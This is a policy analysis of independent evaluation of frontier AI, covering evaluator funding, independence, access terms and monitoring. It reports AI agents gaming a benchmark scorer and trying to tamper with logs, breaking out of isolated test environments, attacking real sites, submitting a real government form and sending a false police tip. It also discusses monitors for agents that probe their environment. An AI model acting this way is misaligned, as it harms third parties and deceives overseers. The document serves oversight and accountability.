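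Investigators can learn only some of this from transcripts. They have to run the model again, as Anthropic did, to learn what an agent would have done in other circumstances. They need the training data to trace the behaviour to its origin, and they need to interview staff about decisions that the data doesn't explain. For example, no transcript of the incident would have shown how Anthropic chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained two versions, one with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. It released the other, largely because employees found it more usable, although it had scored slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake.

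The Hugging Face investigation was much smaller than METR's proposal. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. According to Greenblatt, the agents found a universal way to cheat on the benchmark within four hours. They then spent days trying to make its scorer accept the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

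OpenAI first reported that its agents carried out the attack to steal the benchmark's solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Training a model not to look for answer keys would therefore have left much of the problem unaddressed.

OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they point out. Readers have to trust the investigators' judgment of what was important, but the statement is more informative than silence. Six days may be enough to reconstruct what the agents did, but finding the cause in their training would surely take longer.

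METR has better terms for the Anthropic cases. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with METR. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, which ended on 4 November counting from the announcement on 9 September, but the two sides can extend it. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's pace of research is a separate project, as The Indian Express notes. METR had apparently not published a report on the incidents by 23 November. Its list of updates had none on that date, though the list is incomplete, since it also lacks the Hugging Face report.

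### Is safer testing less realistic?

The most obvious remedy is to check the connection before a test starts, which doesn't make the test any less realistic. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. It now requires outside partners to make this check, state clearly which systems the agent may attack, and monitor tests continuously. All four cases came from one partner, which is why The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as a supply-chain problem. Partners also have to protect themselves from ordinary attackers. METR disclosed in August that someone had stolen one of its access keys, though the key only gave access to public models.

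Isolation can fail even when it is set up properly, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolated environment. Evaluators therefore need live monitoring too. Anthropic's runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. But a monitor has to distinguish permitted attacks from forbidden ones, which is difficult. The classifier that checks actions in Claude Code would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 per cent of the research model's, perhaps because the classifier is instructed not to block intended hacking exercises. Anthropic has since built monitors that stop a run when the agent probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet. These monitors reliably catch the known incidents, but this is weak evidence that they work in general, because Anthropic built them after finding those incidents.

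Two other measures take little effort. Evaluators can give the agent a way to quit, which the early Opus 4.6 lacked. They can also state what is off limits, which almost stopped GPT-6 Astra from attacking outside projects in AISI's simulated exercise. Clear limits don't undermine a test of capability, but in a test of propensity they remove ambiguity that the evaluators may want to study.

Banning live internet access altogether has greater drawbacks, because evaluators then have to simulate the internet, and models may notice. Anthropic nevertheless cut off live access for all internal evaluations in October, until it has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work. A network block is safer than an instruction to the model. In one test, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model submitted a real government form because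 its practice copy had failed to load or the model had closed it by accident.

Anthropic ran its own replication of the Mythos 5 case on a simulated internet. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that something about the situation was fake, so nobody can tell from these results how often the newer models would harm a real company. AISI's live test avoided this problem, but it led to unauthorised actions on real sites.

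Evaluators should decide whether to give a model live internet access based on what the test is for. A model can demonstrate the ability to attack a network whether or not it detects that the network is simulated, so tests of dangerous abilities can stay offline with little loss. Evaluators should reserve live access for questions about behaviour that a simulation can't answer, and they should use harmless tasks, limit the model to a short list of permitted sites and have someone watch the test.

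Stopping tests also has a drawback, because nobody independent can check what the models can do during the pause. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models while it improved its defences. Infosecurity Magazine, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The reason isn't public, so the decision may be unrelated to the incidents.

### Telling the victims, and paying them

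A duty to notify victims doesn't affect how realistic a test is. On 9 October the Trump administration said it was now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and address incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The Philadelphia police had called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable".

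Most of that delay came before Anthropic found the tip. Claude sent it on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later and told the police ten days after that, on 8 October. A duty to notify victims immediately would have saved at most those ten days. To shorten the other 72, the rule would also have to require companies to search their records regularly.

Liability could give companies a reason to prevent such incidents. A civil claim for damages seems more realistic than a criminal prosecution, though the developer and its partner might argue over who should have checked whether the test was online. Many hacking offences require intent, which is hard to establish when neither of them knew that it was. Prosecutors can also decline a case in countries such as the United States, so the rule that Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, described to SC Media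 does not apply everywhere. He said that once a hacked organisation files a criminal complaint, prosecutors must investigate and, if an offence is plausible, indict.

Liability can also discourage companies from looking for incidents if every one they find exposes them to a lawsuit. At least two of the organisations in Anthropic's July cases learned of the intrusion only because Anthropic looked for it. A law could encourage companies to look by reducing penalties for those that find and report their own incidents promptly, and raising penalties for those that kept no usable records or never searched them.

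## Who should do the evaluating, and who should pay?

Anthropic found its first three intrusions in July by searching transcripts that outsiders did not have. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI now say that outsiders should check their work. The open questions are which outsiders should do this and who should pay them.

### Five kinds of evaluator

Evaluators need to understand AI and the danger they are testing for. They also need access to the system, independence from its developer, and enough people and money. Someone also needs the power to act on the results.

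| Evaluator | Knowledge | Access | Independence | Capacity | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Best on their own systems | Complete | None | Large | Can stop a release or a training run |
| Government institutes | Strong on security threats | Mostly voluntary | No need for developers' money, but exposed to politics | Over 100 technical staff in the UK, fewer in the US | Binding in the EU, advisory in the UK and US |
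| Non-profits | Deep in a few areas | By agreement | Often unpaid, but need access | A few dozen people each | Can publish, within their contracts |
| Commercial firms | Strong on how businesses use AI | By contract | Weak if they have other business with the developer | Can grow quickly | Can refuse to endorse a claim |
| Academics | Strong on methods | Mostly public products | Strong | Many people, little computing power | Can publish |

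Developers can act fastest. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it began its review, which no outside body could have done. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) objects that a company can't credibly judge its own product, just as a pharmaceutical firm can't approve its own drug. But pharmaceutical firms do run most trials of their own drugs, and a regulator then examines the data. Developers could likewise keep doing most of the testing, as long as someone else can check the results and overrule the conclusion.

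A government institute has nothing to sell, and it can combine its tests with secret intelligence about real attackers. AISI consulted Britain's cybersecurity agency when building its hardest simulated networks. But an institute's influence depends on the government in power. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Goldfarb and colleagues think regulators rarely have the expertise to design good tests, though this hardly applies to AISI.

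Non-profits can study dangers that no customer would pay anyone to examine, such as agents that secretly keep themselves running. Their weakness is that they are small. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) A larger staff could have checked more of that output.

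Commercial firms can raise capital and hire quickly, and they know how customers use the products. Anthropic gave this as a reason for choosing the consulting firm Accenture, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Firms can also recruit specialists from outside AI. Goldfarb and several of his co-authors work for one such firm, Forum AI, which spent several hundred hours interviewing experts and built automated graders from their standards. When Forum AI's experts judged the neutrality of AI answers about the news, their chance-corrected agreement with each other was 0.72. That is just above the 0.70 minimum Caban suggests for safety scores, so hiring experts doesn't eliminate disagreement.

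*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* warns of conflicts of interest at commercial firms that rank models with private test questions, because these firms also do business with the models' developers.

Academics depend least on developers for their income, and their careers reward finding mistakes in accepted results. Many could do this work, and Brundage and colleagues want to train graduate students and professors as part-time auditors. However, academics usually have to work with public products, on terms that developers set. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) points out that leading companies' terms of service prohibit much outside safety research, so researchers who do it risk bans or legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. A ban could abruptly end a doctoral project, so developers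 have some power even over academics they don't fund.

### What the public bodies do

AISI, part of the British government's technology department, tests the most capable models and researches safeguards. Brundage and colleagues put its resources in January 2026 at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It has no legal power to demand a model, so it could do nothing when Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1. AISI publishes more about its methods and findings than most government bodies, although Brundage and colleagues still call the amount limited. At the end of the year, it published its results on Zero Energy.

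The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Department of Commerce. It tests models under voluntary agreements and works on measurement standards. Brundage and colleagues say CAISI has substantially fewer resources than AISI, but they give no figure. In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. Like METR, it did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to do this.

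The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The Commission said in 2025 that the office had more than 125 staff, but their work covers much more than testing. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, considers the EU furthest ahead because the office was due to gain binding enforcement powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. Developers' cooperation is therefore not purely voluntary. The office's best-known publication is a code of practice for developers, which sets out expectations rather than test results.

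The international network of institutes began in 2024 as an informal group of nine countries and the European Commission, and in December 2025 it took the name Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It compares methods and runs joint tests, but has no authority of its own over developers. Brundage and colleagues list every member except the United States, where most of the leading developers are, as participants in a joint test of agents announced in July 2025.

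These bodies also share expertise with private evaluators. METR is working with AISI, belongs to a consortium run by CAISI's parent agency, and gives the EU AI Office technical assistance. This helps the public bodies learn quickly, but it also means that a government checking a private evaluator's findings may rely partly on the people who produced them.

### Who pays the private evaluators?

METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. In August it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. CNBC compares this with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, although the commitments may cover several years of work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced an earlier grant of about $17 million.

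Losing a developer's goodwill would therefore not hurt METR's finances, but METR still needs access to models. METR has disclosed that this access and its free tokens encourage a "cordial relationship" with the companies, NPR reports. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among those who question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. This addresses concerns about funding, but a donation policy can't remove the personal ties that are also part of Sacks's complaint.

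METR also has a conflict of interest unrelated to donors. It has advised developers on their safety policies, and it now judges whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in such a policy. An evaluator that helped design a rule may be slow to notice that the rule is bad. METR could reduce this problem by leaving reviews of the policies themselves to others.

The other specialists are also small. In January Brundage and colleagues estimated that Apollo Research had 15 to 20 staff. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six Apollo staff will work at OpenAI for four months. Unless Apollo has grown, about a third of its staff are assigned to one client. Transluce specialises in examining the internal workings of models as well as testing their behaviour. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the field's industry group.

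SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, shows how little bargaining power a small evaluator has. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time. It disclosed all this, so readers can at least judge how far to trust the result.

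Vals AI is a for-profit company that builds tests of how well models do industry-specific tasks. CNBC reports that it grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Its investors will expect it to keep growing. If developers become its main customers, Vals AI will have a reason to please them that a foundation-funded group lacks.

Foundations have influence too. Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, lists five donations since March 2025 from one foundation, Coefficient Giving, totaling about $34.6 million. A donor that large could affect what Epoch chooses to study, even if it never comments on a result. Epoch's published list of large donors lets outsiders look for this influence, and every evaluator could easily publish a similar list.

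### The Accenture arrangement

Accenture is the hardest case. In September Anthropic chose it to be the first outside evaluator to work inside the company. Faculty, the part of Accenture that specialises in AI, is in charge of the evaluation. Anthropic pays for this directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies have also run a joint business group since a partnership announced in December 2025. NPR describes that relationship as promoting the use of Anthropic's tools in businesses, and found that neither company's press release mentioned the potential conflict of interest.

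Accenture is large enough that it could probably lose Anthropic's fees without much trouble, which makes it less dependent than a small firm with one big client. Their joint business is the bigger problem, because a damaging safety report would make it harder for Accenture's consultants to sell Claude. Anthropic's October statement requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess and do not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may well meet those requirements and still have a strong interest in a good result.

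More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations proposed a stricter test in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), dated 18 September. They say developers should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or do other significant business with them. They also say evaluators should accept no reward that depends on their findings. They ask for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report.

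The letter doesn't object to a developer paying its evaluator. OpenAI's offer to pay assessors regardless of their findings and Anthropic's fee to Accenture would both be acceptable on this point. The joint business group would not be if it counts as significant, which it very likely does. Staff of METR, Transluce, SecureBio and Vals AI signed the letter in a personal capacity. They also have an interest in the rule, because their employers could get work that would otherwise go to a consulting firm. It is still a good rule, and financial auditors have long had to keep auditing separate from consulting.

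### Does it matter who pays?

Brundage and colleagues argue that when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit, they may approve everything, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. The best experimental evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there needed a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor.

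Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year randomised trial that they ran with the state's regulator at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The 240 plants in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, part of the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy, as judged by these repeat measurements.

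Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59 per cent. They must therefore have passed at least 88 per cent of the plants that broke the limit (52 out of every 59). Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in the measurements. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from the regulator.

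Under the old system, auditors gave false figures for the amount of dust in a chimney when the factory was their customer, even though a second engineer could check the measurement. That should worry anyone who lets AI companies choose their evaluators, because a judgment that a model's risk is "low" is much harder to check. Evaluators therefore have more room to make errors in the company's favour, including errors they don't notice.

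But the trial doesn't show that payment was the main cause. The researchers simultaneously changed the choice of auditor, the source of the money and the chance of getting caught, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The repeat measurements quite possibly caused most of the effect, so a pooled fee without any checks might achieve much less than the trial did.

The reform would also be harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors, while AI has a handful of leading developers and very few qualified evaluators. Gujarat's regulator could also punish a factory based on an honest report, whereas in most countries nobody can yet punish an AI developer that way.

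The biggest difference is that factories had to let an auditor in, whereas an AI developer can usually refuse. An evaluator that takes no money from developers therefore still has a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR's record is mixed, since it left some redactions uncontested in May to protect these relations but publicly disagreed with Anthropic about its threshold in November. Developers don't pay METR now, so changing who pays it would not change its need for access.

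### Pooled fees and random assignment

In a pooled system, developers pay into a fund and someone else pays the evaluators from it. Brundage and colleagues list several versions, including a levy on the industry and a fund run by a regulator. They don't recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works best, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. Anthropic also says funding should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

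The cost is not an obstacle. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a limited assessment costs $300,000 to $600,000, one lasting several months costs $1 million or more, and continuous auditing with deep access costs several million dollars a year. If ten developers each needed $5 million a year, the pool would need $50 million a year. Anthropic alone expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in its work with Accenture, an average of at least $200 million a year, or four times the pool.

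Qualified evaluators are scarcer than money. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that a few hundred people worldwide, including government staff, specialize full-time in evaluating frontier AI safety. Ten teams the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic would need 60 people, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A funding pool could pay for training, but new evaluators will need time to become skilled.

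Pooled funding also does little if developers still choose the evaluator, because an organisation that wrote a harsh report would still lose its next job. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect, Clubic reports. The most important difference is that a bank doesn't pick its examiner. OpenAI, by contrast, can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams, according to Mother Jones.

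Random assignment would end that choice, but it works poorly with so few candidates. If only two organisations can test for biological risks, a developer can easily guess which one it will get. Companies also have legitimate worries about security. One possible compromise is to draw from a list of qualified evaluators and let the developer reject one name, giving a reason that the evaluator may publish. The fund could also enlarge the pool by drawing individual experts from several organisations to form a team.

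To protect trade secrets, developers have considered barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. If this applied to whole organisations, a commercial evaluator could end up with a single client. Auditors in other industries commonly treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of their fees. Staying within those limits would require at least ten or seven clients of equal size, respectively, which Brundage and colleagues concede may be unrealistic for frontier AI. Applying the restriction to individual employees is much better. METR already keeps the work of its team at Anthropic secret from colleagues on other projects.

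### Accreditation and an overseer

Accreditation would give evaluators a credential that they could lose. It would help a government or customer that can't judge an evaluator's competence. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic level covering AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with additional endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. People without the credential could still do technical work in a limited role.

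Accreditation would do much less for independence, since a well-trained auditor can still want to please a client. Auditors might also be accredited in methods that will soon be out of date, because there are no agreed detailed criteria yet for a good audit of frontier AI. An expensive credential could shut out small groups and academics. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, AFP reports, and introducing strict accreditation too early could have that result.

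An overseer of auditors is the closest equivalent to the repeat measurements in Gujarat. The United States created one for financial auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI, with government-approved standards and the authority to withdraw accreditation. It could have a second team repeat an audit with the same access. They want many of its board members to come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for either industry to control the overseer. They also suggest letting several governments appoint members.

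Such a body wouldn't need to repeat many audits. With ten developers and two audits each a year, repeating a fifth would mean four a year. But the second team would have to come from the same small field and might go easy on people it knows. It would also need the model version, harness and transcripts that the first team used, so the overseer should require auditors and developers to keep them. Repeating audits seems the most valuable of the proposals, because an evaluator whose work may be repeated has a reason to be accurate whoever pays.

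Several of the people proposing these institutions would work in them. Brundage runs an organisation that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Fathom, a policy non-profit that wants governments to license independent verifiers, helped draft a bill in the US Congress to do so, CNBC reports. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues, like Brundage and colleagues, that evaluators who rely on large developers for revenue will start approving everything. These groups have useful experience, but legislators should also hear from people who won't gain from a larger market for audits.

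### Insurers and government buyers

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a good reason to pay for an honest audit. This could work well for ordinary failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's data, but it works poorly for catastrophes. An insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million loses the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to care about the difference. Brundage and colleagues likewise expect insurance to help mainly with the risks of using AI systems, and less with those of developing frontier models. Some insurers are also moving to exclude harm from AI. Governments often have to approve such exclusions, and Brundage and colleagues want them to decide quickly, so that companies know which risks their insurance doesn't cover.

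Governments can also refuse to buy unaudited AI services, starting with health and defence. They could do this without a law covering the whole industry, but it would miss developers that don't sell to governments. It would also miss models that a company uses only internally, unless the contract required an audit of the whole company.

Requirements of this kind create demand for auditors. A commentary in Fortune (2026) supports the bill before Congress for that reason, arguing that independent verification would become a separate field and attract engineers who now work for developers. But more demand could also make audits worse. If developers need a certificate to sell their systems and may choose who issues it, they will favour the cheapest and most lenient auditors, as in Gujarat. Governments should therefore decide who selects and checks auditors before making audits a condition of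 sale.

Developers don't have to wait for that. Anthropic could pay for evaluations through an independent fund and ask AISI to draw the evaluators from a list. It would no longer choose its evaluators, but it would still decide what they could see.

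## What must evaluators be allowed to see and to publish?

Evaluators can check a claim only if they can see the evidence for or against it. Anyone with a paid account can test whether a chatbot refuses a certain request, but an evaluator needs internal records to find out whether the developer has failed to disclose an incident. A developer that controls access therefore controls which of its claims outsiders can test, even if someone else chooses and pays the evaluators. If it also controls publication, it decides how much of the results the public learns.

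### What each kind of access makes checkable

| Access | Example of a claim an evaluator could check |
|---|---|
| Public product | The product refuses to help with a biological weapon |
| Version without safeguards | The model couldn't give useful help even if the filters failed |
| Full written reasoning | A low score reflects the model's ability, not deliberate underperformance |
| Weights, or permission to fine-tune | A thief couldn't bring out a dangerous ability with further training |
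| Training data, rewards and checkpoints | Training did not reward the model for hiding its mistakes |
| Internal records | The company's monitor covers nearly all of its agents' work |
| Staff interviews | Staff follow the written safety policy even when a deadline is near |

Wider access has let evaluators reach conclusions that test scores alone could not support. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, the team that tested GPT-4 in 2023 could neither fine-tune it nor examine the final version, and considered both necessary to judge its risky abilities reliably. Two years later, METR could read GPT-5's written reasoning, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" of questions about the model. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that an AI review of the reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

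For its review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report in 2025, METR received existing internal materials and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Existing materials deserve more trust than written answers, because a company can't as easily tailor a memo that staff wrote months earlier for their own use. The company can still choose which memos to hand over, though. Interviews help with this, because an employee may mention a document or a problem that the evaluator didn't know to ask about.

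### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit justifies. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. This was the highest level reached in practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, their near-term goal for the companies with the most advanced models, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company. At AAL-3, auditors would make even fewer assumptions, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

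Brundage and colleagues think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. One difficulty is that, to rule out deception, an auditor has to know that nothing is missing. Complete and accurate logs of ten training runs, for example, don't prove that there was no eleventh. To establish that, the auditor would have to account for all the company's computing power, including any it rents. The auditor would also need proof that the model under test is the one in use and that nobody has altered the records. Even an honest company can hand over false records, such as the spoofed transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

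Such an audit would be hard to organise because it would need many qualified people with wide access for a long time. Brundage and colleagues want governments, donors and AI companies to fund research on these problems, and they want the leading companies to start trying AAL-3 methods.

### The September pledges and what followed

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later, as Reuters reports. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". But two people told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over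 the full text of reports.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced terms for three tiers of outside evaluators, which CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The third tier adds access close to an employee's, and so far only METR has it. Its six staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

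Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can make METR remove information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's employees may talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, except about customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. The exclusion of architecture could matter because METR would find it hard to investigate a concern like the one experts had about GPT-6 Astra's looped network.

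OpenAI's terms of 16 November differ between its four assessors. Apollo Research will examine four claims, which thezvi quotes: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will get relevant code, datasets, and reinforcement learning results that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and will also be able to query intermediate checkpoints. This access suits the first claim in particular, because nobody can tell what training rewarded from the finished model alone.

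METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depended on an agreement about its scope. Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. Transluce and OpenAI intend to run a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027 on how evaluation results influence decisions to release a model. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a technical contractor's than an auditor's.

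The two agreements that can best be compared are METR's with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI:

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and practices | Four claims, for agreed models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Staff may talk as to a colleague, except on three subjects | Staff whom OpenAI has approved |
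| Publishing what staff say | No separate restriction announced | Only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |
| Redaction | Narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions |
| Comment on redactions | May say whether they were justified | May explain how they affect the conclusions |

OpenAI has agreed not to remove or withhold evidence merely because it is unfavourable. However, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that it may still do so on grounds that include security and the protection of intellectual property. These grounds can easily apply to unfavourable evidence too.

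### Do the agreements keep the pledges?

OpenAI's terms fall short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Employees therefore can't easily raise concerns in confidence, and OpenAI's recent dismissal of three safety researchers may discourage others from trying.

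The restriction on publishing what staff say could also hide a serious problem. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a colleague switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo may publish this only if it confirms it independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. But if the monitor also kept the records, Apollo may have no evidence to confirm it. If OpenAI then refused to attest, Apollo could report the refusal and how this limited its conclusions, but not what the engineer had said. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story. OpenAI could largely serve that purpose by letting Apollo publish the claim as unconfirmed, together with OpenAI's reply.

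thezvi welcomes the four projects but points out that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention Altman's pledge. It referred instead to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, as ITPro reports. The four projects may well satisfy the accord. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

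The terms for evaluators have improved somewhat since METR and Redwood Research checked OpenAI's monitoring in the summer. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI had the two evaluators accompanied on site. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not independently disclose what OpenAI redacted from it. By contrast, the November terms let Apollo explain the effect of redactions.

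Anthropic comes closer to keeping its pledge, but only with METR. Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish their observations without prior restrictions. Evaluators in the first tier don't have that freedom. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. Commenting would be enough to correct a newcomer's mistakes, but the right of approval also lets Anthropic block an accurate report.

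Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House accord, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, but none appears to have announced comparable terms for embedded evaluators. However, Google and Meta gave METR access to internal models for its Frontier Risk Report, and xAI has given METR access and free tokens for evaluations.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

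METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research is the most detailed example of what deep access can produce. It began before the September pledges, and Anthropic describes it as separate from them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers work from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR also examined data on training, computing power, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, as well as Anthropic's own analyses and forecasts. It used its free tokens from Anthropic mostly to analyse the data.

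METR based its estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score.

That interval understates the uncertainty because it assumes that METR chose the right method. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR says this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, which could exaggerate the later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the first explanation is right, the true acceleration is smaller than 1.9.

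Taking its other evidence into account, METR also made the broader judgment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. This range is the evaluators' opinion, not the output of a statistical method, although thezvi calls it a confidence interval in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared METR's overall judgment.

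METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of it to AI. In informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't translate directly into faster progress for the company.

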